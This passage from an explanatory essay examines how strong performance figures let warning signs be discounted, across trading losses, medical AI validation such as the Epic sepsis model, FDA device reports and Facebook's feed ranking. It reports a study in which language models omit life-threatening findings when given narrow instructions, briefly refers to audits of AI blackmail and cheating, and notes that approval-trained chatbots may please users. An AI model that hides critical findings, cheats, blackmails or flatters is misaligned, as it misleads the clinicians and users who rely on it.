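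In late 2011, the traders made about $400 million when the parent company of American Airlines filed for bankruptcy. In the first three months of 2012, the face value of the contracts in their portfolio roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion. From January to April, the portfolio broke the bank's risk limits more than 330 times, or about four times per trading day.

One of those limits applied to *value at risk*, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose on all but its worst days. At the end of January, after the traders' unit had exceeded its limit, the bank adopted a new model that cut the unit's measured risk by about half. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions. In February, a different measure suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager dismissed the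 result as "garbage."

This is much better evidence of explaining a sign away than anything in the Knight case, because people received the warnings, discussed them and found reasons not to believe them. Some of the 330 breaches also fit the pattern of acceptance, because managers knew that the portfolio was over its limits and allowed the trading to continue. With so many breaches, managers would have learned less from each one, much as happened with routine anomalies on the shuttle.

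The timing makes the traders' success a less convincing explanation for why managers excused the breaches. The portfolio lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, so most of the warnings arrived while it was losing money. If profits were the only reason for excusing the breaches, managers should have become stricter as the losses grew. Earlier profits may well have helped the traders get permission for such a large position. But by February and March, a wish to avoid admitting a loss, or to win the money back, would explain the managers' leniency at least as well.

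### Why profit is a poor guide

Even an honest and careful manager would have trouble judging a trading system by its profits, because they depend heavily on luck. Suppose a strategy earns 5 percent a year on average, and its annual returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After n years, the uncertainty in its measured average return (the standard error) is 10/√n points. This takes 16 years to fall to 2.5 points, which would put the true average of 5 percent two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Few firms wait that long to decide whether a strategy works.

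Firms also choose the most successful strategies from many candidates. If a firm tries 64 worthless strategies, each with an even chance of making money in any year, it can expect one of them to be profitable six years in a row. That strategy will have an impressive record, and the firm will probably increase its budget.

Strategies with rare, large losses are more dangerous still. Suppose a strategy makes $1 million in 98 percent of months and loses $60 million in the other 2 percent. Its average result is

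0.98 × $1 million − 0.02 × $60 million = −$0.22 million a month

so the firm would be better off without it. Yet the chance of 24 profitable months in a row is 0.98^24, or about 62 percent. Most firms that tried it would therefore see two years of steady gains. The total profit since the start is also highest immediately before the first large loss, when managers have the most reason to be pleased with the strategy.

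To see how much such a record should reassure anyone, suppose half of a firm's strategies are fragile in this way and the other half are sound and make $1 million every month. Reviewers then find an anomaly in one strategy, such as positions larger than it should need. As in the insurer's case, suppose they would find such an anomaly in 60 percent of fragile strategies and 10 percent of sound ones.

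| Profitable months in a row | Profit so far | Chance that the strategy is fragile | Chance after an anomaly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 50% | 86% |
| 12 | $12 million | 44% | 82% |
| 24 | $24 million | 38% | 79% |
| 60 | $60 million | 23% | 64% |

A year without a losing month is some evidence that a strategy is sound, and five such years are a fair amount of evidence. But when an anomaly appears, a perfect two-year record reduces the chance that the strategy is fragile only from 86 to 79 percent. A manager who dismisses the anomaly because the strategy has never had a losing month gives the record far too much weight.

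The profit record can be even less reassuring than the example suggests, because a successful strategy usually attracts more money. Even if the chance of a large loss stays at 2 percent, as the example assumes, a larger investment means a larger loss. If the firm doubles its investment after two good years, it will earn $2 million a month, but the next large loss will be $120 million, five times the profit from those two years.

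The sound strategies in the example are also unrealistically steady. Real ones have losing months, so they can look worse than a fragile strategy that has not failed yet. Suppose a sound strategy makes an average of $0.5 million a month, with a standard deviation of $3 million, and its monthly results are independent and roughly normally distributed. Over two years, it has about a 79 percent chance of earning less than the $24 million from a fragile strategy that does not fail in that time, so a manager who ranked the two by profit would usually choose the fragile one.

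Firms should still consider profits. A long run of losses is a good reason to stop a strategy, and reviewers can learn more from profits if they also ask where the money came from. At Two Sigma, that would have meant asking whether a model contributed anything that the others did not. But a profit record gives very little information about a fault that has not yet had a chance to cause a loss.

### What a regulator found at ten trading firms

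Case records cannot show how common such weaknesses are at firms that have avoided disaster. Supervisory reviews are somewhat better evidence, because regulators also examine firms where nothing has gone badly wrong. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that use algorithms to trade and published the results in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025).

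All ten firms the FCA reviewed had adequate controls for checking orders before they reached the market. At many of them, an order that failed these checks could not leave the firm's own systems. The firms' self-assessments had also improved since a 2018 review. Their controls would probably have made it harder for Knight's faulty orders to get out, although the FCA did not test that particular failure.

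Most of the weaknesses concerned people's ability to question a system. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. Some firms tested their systems in too narrow a range of market conditions. Some focused on whether an algorithm worked and considered possible misconduct more thoroughly only after it had begun trading. In some cases, a few employees had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. However well the system is performing, messages can then go unheeded because of how the company handles them, as happened at Knight.

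The FCA also found practices that would make warning signs harder to discount. Many firms kept an inventory of what each algorithm was supposed to do, which reviewers can compare with its behavior. Some checked whether staff had misclassified important changes to algorithms as minor. When moving an established algorithm into a new market, many firms reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one rather than relying on its record elsewhere, even if it had worked well there for years.

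These findings are more reassuring than the disasters, but they are hard to turn into rates because the FCA mostly wrote of "some" or "many" firms and the sample of ten was small. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's later reply to an information request, confirms that the regulator required two of the ten firms to give formal assurances of progress, called attestations. The review did not compare how firms treated their more and less profitable algorithms, so it cannot show whether profit led to weaker scrutiny.

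Some firms took random samples of closed alerts and reviewed them again. If they also recorded how profitable each algorithm was when staff closed the alert, they could see whether staff wrongly dismissed more alerts about the profitable ones. The sample would also include mistakes that never led to a loss. More profitable algorithms might differ in other ways, but a firm could reduce that problem by hiding the profit figures from a randomly chosen half of the staff who review alerts.

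## Medical AI: validation studies and device records

A hospital may never learn that a diagnostic model missed a patient, because staff rarely recheck the patients it did not flag. Hospitals therefore depend on studies of a model's accuracy, and most of these studies lead with a single number.

### How one accuracy figure can hide a dangerous error

The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compare an AUC of 0.5 to a coin flip, while 1 means a perfect ranking.

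The AUC averages over all such pairs, so a small group of patients has little influence on it. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's patients have a lung disease, 950 of them in a common form and 50 in a rare form that kills quickly. The calculation compares both groups with the same healthy patients, so

AUC = 0.95 × AUC (common form) + 0.05 × AUC (rare form)

Now the hospital replaces its old model with a new one. All the numbers here are invented.

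| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC for the common form | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| AUC for the rare form | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Overall AUC | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Common cases caught, out of 950 | 665 | 760 |
| Rare cases caught, out of 50 | 30 | 10 |
| All cases caught, out of 1,000 | 695 | 770 |

The new model has a higher AUC and identifies 75 more patients, but it ranks patients with the rare form below healthy people more than half the time. If 1 percent of missed patients with the common form die and 50 percent of those with the rare form die, deaths among missed patients rise from about 13 to about 22.

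A model can perform well overall but poorly on an important subgroup of patients, a problem researchers call *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20 percent on medically important subgroups. These differences arise because labels are coarse. "Lung cancer," for example, covers solid and partly solid tumors in different parts of the lung. In another case, many X-rays labeled as showing a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which is the treatment. A model did much worse on patients who did not have a drain yet, the group that most needs the condition to be noticed.

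A model can also learn where an image came from. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US institutions. About 34 percent of the images from one institution showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other, so guessing "pneumonia" for every image from the first and no others would have given an AUC of 0.86. The networks could tell the two institutions apart almost perfectly. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those institutions but about 0.82 on images from a third.

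Eight years later, the problem remains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists site-specific marks among the cues behind such failures, and notes that medically important groups often don't match the information developers have about each patient. The usual check is to compare results by recorded categories such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot find errors caused by unrecorded image features. Until someone thinks to separate out the right patients, a hidden subgroup error therefore doesn't appear as an anomaly that anyone could discount.

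### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are hard to recognize. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading seller of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

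In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis at 12 percent.

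Many of the misses did no harm because clinicians gave 60 percent of the missed patients timely antibiotics anyway, Healthcare Innovation reports. The other missed patients, about 680 people, were not treated in time. The model flagged 183 others who had not received timely antibiotics, so it caught about a fifth of the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Elsewhere, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4 percent reduction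 in deaths among sepsis patients.

The point about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. The AUC also covers every possible threshold, so Michigan's choice cannot explain a result of 0.63. The point about the 183 patients is better, because a mediocre model can be worth having if it finds people whom staff overlook. Here, though, clinicians would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each overlooked patient.

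Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from differences in what each side counted as a success. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the medically meaningful one.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's accuracy depends on the timing of its predictions. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time leaving out more of the late predictions.

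| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the risk score rises, and an evaluation that includes this score counts it as a prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The flaw therefore improves the model's measured performance, as it does for an insurance system that copies the contractor's estimate. Some of the drop in the table is probably unrelated to this flaw, because early predictions also have fewer test results to draw on.

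Later studies broadly confirmed the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, with hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies in the review had tested its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adjust the sepsis model to their own patients.

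*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the sepsis model, released in 2022, on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version outperformed the first in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But at a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The right threshold also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's setting could get very different results.

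The second version also provides a real example of misses that the AUC does not show. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested this version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Age of patients | AUC | Sepsis cases | Share flagged |
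| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 34 | 0.87 | 54 | 35% |
| 34 to 69 | 0.86 | 445 | 59% |
| Over 69 | 0.75 | 550 | 67% |

The model had its highest AUC in the youngest patients, but it missed a larger share of sepsis cases in that group than in either older group. This can happen because the AUC for an age group only measures how well the model ranks patients within that group. Young patients with sepsis tended to score higher than other young patients, but often not high enough to reach the threshold, which was the same for people in their seventies. The 35 percent figure is rough because it is based on only 54 cases, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

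Tuttle and colleagues found that the overall AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour instead of using each patient's highest score. The hourly analysis gave about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the usual analysis. Clinicians get alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to what they experience.

### Whether hospitals discounted the signs or never looked

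In most of this record, warning signs seem to have been missed because nobody checked for them. According to Healthcare Innovation, which draws on a report in *Wired*, Singh became curious about the model after the university's health system asked him to chair a committee on machine learning. His hospital had licensed a product that the vendor described as highly accurate but that no independent researcher had checked. Finding the missed cases meant comparing the alerts with patients' records afterwards, which a nurse on the ward had no way to do.

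More hospitals now check their predictive models, but many still do not. In a study described by the University of Minnesota, 61 percent of US hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. In a 2024 survey, 82 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had checked the accuracy of at least some models, and 71 percent had checked all or most.

The vendor's good figures may have made a local check seem unnecessary. But checks also take staff and money, and better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do them. Every hospital saw the same figures from Epic, so the sepsis record alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. A comparison between Epic's products is slightly more informative. Patel and colleagues found four published outside studies of the two models with the highest AUCs reported by Epic (about 0.9),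 three of one model and one of the other. They found seven studies of a model with a reported AUC of 0.80 and five of a model with a reported AUC of 0.73. One would expect this pattern if high scores discouraged checking, but the models also differ in age, use and importance, and most internal checks never appear in a journal.

Staff did notice the problem they could see, which was the number of alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses complained that there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals in the study, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 over six weeks around the first COVID-19 cases, while the number of patients fell by 35 percent.

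STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* describes the same reaction more widely, with doctors ignoring the alerts and hospitals turning them off. This is nearly the opposite of discounting, since people ignored the model because it was so often wrong. It can still hurt patients, because doctors who have learned to dismiss alerts will also dismiss the correct ones.

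More than 100 health care organizations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, and only their committee minutes could show why. Some may have tested it and found that it worked tolerably well for their patients. Others may have known about its weaknesses but kept it because replacing it was inconvenient, or may never have read the research.

### A more accurate model that researchers set aside

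In at least one case, researchers gave an anomaly more weight than a better score. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, in order to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

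Another team exposed the anomaly by training a different kind of model on the same data, one that produced rules people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. When the researchers asked about the rule, they learned that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care, and the extra care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

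Suppose asthma raises the risk of death from 10 to 15 percent under ordinary care, and intensive care cuts it to 5 percent. A model trained on hospital records will estimate the risk at 5 percent. Its test data come from the same hospitals, so the estimate will look correct in testing. The mistake appears only when someone uses the prediction to send asthma patients home, where their risk is 15 percent. A higher AUC on those records could not have revealed this, and a model that ignored the pattern would have scored slightly worse.

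The neural network was unreadable, so nobody had seen the rule inside it, but it had learned from the same data and had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network might contain other such patterns that no readable model had happened to expose. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, whose workings they could inspect.

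Several circumstances made it easier to reject the network because of the anomaly. Doctors could explain exactly how the anomaly would kill people, and the same explanation showed why the network's high score did not make it safe. A usable alternative existed. The network was still a research project, so no hospital depended on it and nobody had to admit to a mistake that had already harmed patients. This account comes from Caruana, who trained the neural networks himself and told the story about two decades later.

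The decision meant choosing a model with an AUC of 0.77 over one with 0.86. The less accurate model makes more ordinary errors, some of which could also have sent the wrong patients home. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues avoided most of this loss of accuracy with a model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph that doctors can read and correct. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable methods they tried, and it showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for some other serious conditions.

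### Findings outside the assigned task

Hospitals often give an AI system one narrow job, such as assessing a lung nodule (a small spot on a scan). *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tests whether general-purpose models given such a job leave out dangerous findings they would otherwise report. The idea comes from an experiment in which 83 percent of radiologists searching for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scan.

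Shin built 64 written radiology cases by pairing eight descriptions of a nodule with eight life-threatening findings, such as a collapsed lung with dangerous pressure in the chest. Four models each received every case with three different instructions. The table shows how often the models mentioned the life-threatening finding.

| Model | "Report all significant findings" | "Give a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
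| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The last column is expected, because the models were instructed to mention nothing else. The middle column matters more, since a busy doctor could easily make that request. In a second run, the models completed the nodule work-up in 91 percent of cases, so they would have scored highly on a test of the work-up alone. But the two GPT-4o models left out the life-threatening finding about 80 percent of the time.

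Three larger models then received 24 of the cases. GPT-5 never mentioned the extra finding when its instructions focused on the nodule, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request were usable for the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, even when the instruction forbade it. The developer seemed to matter more than the model's general ability, as in the audits of blackmail and cheating.

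Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count ribs. The GPT-4o models never mentioned the object. The two smaller Claude models reported the star about half the time, and all four usually reported it when asked to describe everything.

These results have several limits. The written cases came from templates and stated the finding in words, which is easier to notice than a finding in an image. Results from tests that used a star may not apply to disease. Two language models judged the answers and read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they could have missed a warning at the end. When Shin repeated part of the test three weeks later with full answers, the GPT-4o models mentioned the finding in 19 to 20 percent of cases instead of 8 to 9 percent. Both rates are very low, but the difference suggests that the exact figures are unreliable. All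 the models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026.

It is also debatable whether the omission is a fault in the model, since a hospital buys a nodule detector to find nodules. But clinicians may assume that a system with excellent results would have reported a collapsed lung. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, physicians did much worse on chest X-rays after receiving wrong advice.

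Shin had a second model reread each case along with the first model's report and look for critical omissions. It recovered the finding in all 24 cases, but it also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with nothing to find. If those rates held and one scan in 100 contained such a finding, the second model would raise 100 correct alerts and more than 1,200 false ones per 10,000 scans. The hospital would miss fewer findings, but it would take on the kind of alert burden that led Michigan's nurses to complain.

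### Injury reports and recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices on the market. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters investigation, cites at least 1,401 reports about devices that use AI between 2021 and October 2025.

Reuters looked most closely at the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. According to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other harmful events,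 and at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued, and one argues in the lawsuit that the product was "arguably safer" before the AI changes, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. In a reply quoted by Patsnap, Integra said that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and the injuries.

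Integra has an obvious interest in this answer, but it is right about what the reports can show. Reports rose from roughly three a year to roughly 25, but the published counts do not include the number of operations. If surgeons also used the device about nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. People may report more after a new feature or a lawsuit draws attention to a device. Even a real rise per operation could have come from other changes to the product or from surgeons taking on harder cases. Low counts don't show that a device is safe either, because many injuries are never reported. Drug regulators have statistical methods for finding suspicious patterns in reports like these, but a pattern is only a reason to investigate.

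Better evidence would start with the number of operations performed with each version of the software. Investigators could then compare injury rates among similar patients and check the device's logs to see whether it displayed the wrong position before each injury.

The records also don't show that good performance led anyone to overlook a TruDi fault. According to Modern Diplomacy, a lawsuit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product for marketing reasons, set a target of only 80 percent accuracy and released it with safety problems unresolved. If that is true, the system's scores were not good, and managers accepted a known weakness because they expected the product to sell.

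Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault than individual reports, because a company or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. In 2025 Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 FDA-authorized AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market with no reported clinical testing, and the FDA's usual route for such devices often does not require any. Tom's Hardware, summarizing Reuters, puts the recall rate for AI devices at twice the baseline. It adds that 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA division had left or lost their jobs, which leaves fewer people to examine new devices.

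Early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. They do not show that anyone ignored a warning, since a quick recall may mean the company took the first complaints seriously. To find out whether good results delay recalls, researchers would need the date of the first complaint about each fault, the date of the recall, and the accuracy the company reported in between.

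## Recommender systems: internal documents, audits and court records

For Facebook, unlike most medical devices, there is a partial dated record of warnings, performance figures and decisions. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, and trials in 2026 revealed more. Many concern *recommender systems*, which choose the posts, videos or accounts each user sees. Companies judge these systems largely by engagement, meaning how much people click, comment, share and keep watching.

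### How a feed is ranked

For each post it could show, the software predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

In April 2023 Twitter's recommender system scored posts and put those with the highest scores at the top. Its formula covered ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

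To decide whether to change a weight, engineers try the new value on a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. If the target measure rises, they usually ship the change. This test reliably shows how a change affects the target, but it can't detect effects that nobody measures.

Suppose that per 1,000 views, a family photo gets 100 likes and 5 comments, and a post that starts an argument gets 30 likes and 20 comments. If a like is worth one point, which post ranks higher depends on how many points a comment is worth.

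| Points per comment | Score of the photo | Score of the argument | Shown first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 105 | 50 | Photo |
| 4 | 120 | 110 | Photo |
| 5 | 125 | 130 | Argument |
| 30 | 250 | 630 | Argument |

If a million people each see only one of these posts, raising the weight from 4 to 5 increases comments from 5,000 to 20,000. An engineer whose target is comments would call the test a great success. But if 1 percent of posts like the photo and 10 percent of posts like the argument contain a false claim, the same change raises views of false claims from 10,000 to 100,000. A real feed has many candidate posts, so the shift would be more gradual.

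Serious but rare harms are hard to detect even when a company looks for them. Suppose a change raises the share of users who are active each day from 60 to 61 percent, and the number who come to serious harm from 10 to 12 per 100,000. In a test with 100,000 people in each group, the 1,000 extra active users would be far too many to be due to chance, but the two extra cases of harm could easily be. Across a service with three billion users, the same increase would mean 60,000 more people seriously harmed. Unless the company has other measures that can halt a launch, the test result will support launching the change.

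### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the main feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a less publicized motive found in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

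Under the new point system, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Extra multipliers depended on how well the people involved knew each other. According to an internal note described by KVIA, the weights came from experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual. Facebook used the results to predict how many more posts people would then write. The weights therefore reflected how well each response kept people posting rather than how much readers valued what they saw.

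The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. People also found posts shared by close contacts more meaningful.

In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had become worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. Facebook's data scientists cited the complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They concluded that the problem was the algorithm's heavy weighting of reshares, because misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 two researchers reported that one Polish party's social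 media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm.

Some of this evidence is weak on its own. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, and a party that runs negative posts has reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count started at the time of the clashes over Catalonia in late 2017, before the change. The surveys and the staff's analysis of reshares are better evidence. An outside report from 2019, described by Nieman Lab (2021), also found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns.

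Staff proposed several remedies, including reducing "downstream MSI," a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share as the posts moved along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

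### The angry reaction

The best-known detail in the documents is that, from 2017, Facebook counted an angry emoji as five likes. It gave the same weight to the other four reactions it had added beside the like button. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, quote a staff member who warned that favoring "controversial" posts could let in more spam and abuse. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

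In 2018 Facebook reduced the weight of every reaction to four. In 2019 staff proposed cutting the weights of the reactions most common on harmful posts, but managers dropped the plan at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won when the company did not treat emotions differently. In 2020 the company cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5. That September it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to two.

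The data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and one document reported no effect on how active people were. Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, for instance by no longer counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry emoji signal may not explain all of the improvement.

The small number of "angry" clicks helps explain why activity held up. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion loves. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have been worth less than 2 percent of the points from these three buttons. But they were concentrated on the worst posts, so removing them could change which posts reached the top without affecting most of the feed. The small share also supports the complaint in Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*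 that *The Washington Post* focused on anger when the extra weight had applied to all the new reactions.

| Proposed change | What Facebook did | Reported reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the downstream boost for civic and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020 | Early tests reduced the spread of false content |
| Extend this to other topics | Did not adopt it broadly in 2020 | Zuckerberg did not want a material loss of MSI |
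| Give different reactions different weights worldwide | Rejected in 2019 | Caution about distinguishing between emotions |
| Stop counting the angry reaction | Adopted in September 2020 | Evidence of harm, and research showing that users disliked receiving it |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Expanded tests in August 2021 | The downsides for sensitive topics outweighed the benefits |

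Facebook denied that it had caused the anger. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that people will exploit any optimization and that the company had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. Both points have some merit, but the integrity team had found this problem and proposed solutions, and the dispute is about how the company responded to them.

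### What outside audits found

Outside researchers can test one part of the staff's diagnosis by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one. Milli and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel, what emotions its author expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

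The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. The researchers asked about partisanship and the other political side only for political tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | – | +0.24 |
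| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A manager who looked only at time spent would have missed that users wanted fewer of the political tweets the ranked feed chose. Developers who train chatbots on users' approval face a related problem, because people may approve of answers that don't serve them well.

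The comparison is careful but limited. It covers a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The algorithm also influences whom people follow, so it affected the chronological feed too. Ranking may make a feed angrier without making people lastingly more hostile. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and others, which found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over a period of up to three months.

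Ranking tweets by what users say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the roughly 20 tweets this way for each user, the feed became less angry and less partisan. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool might do better.

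### The 2026 trials

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced several trials in 2026 over harm to young users. The most detailed public findings came from New Mexico, where a jury found in March that the company had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. WTOP (2026) reported that Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal. Its lawyers argued that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content. A judge then heard further evidence and ruled in August that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance.

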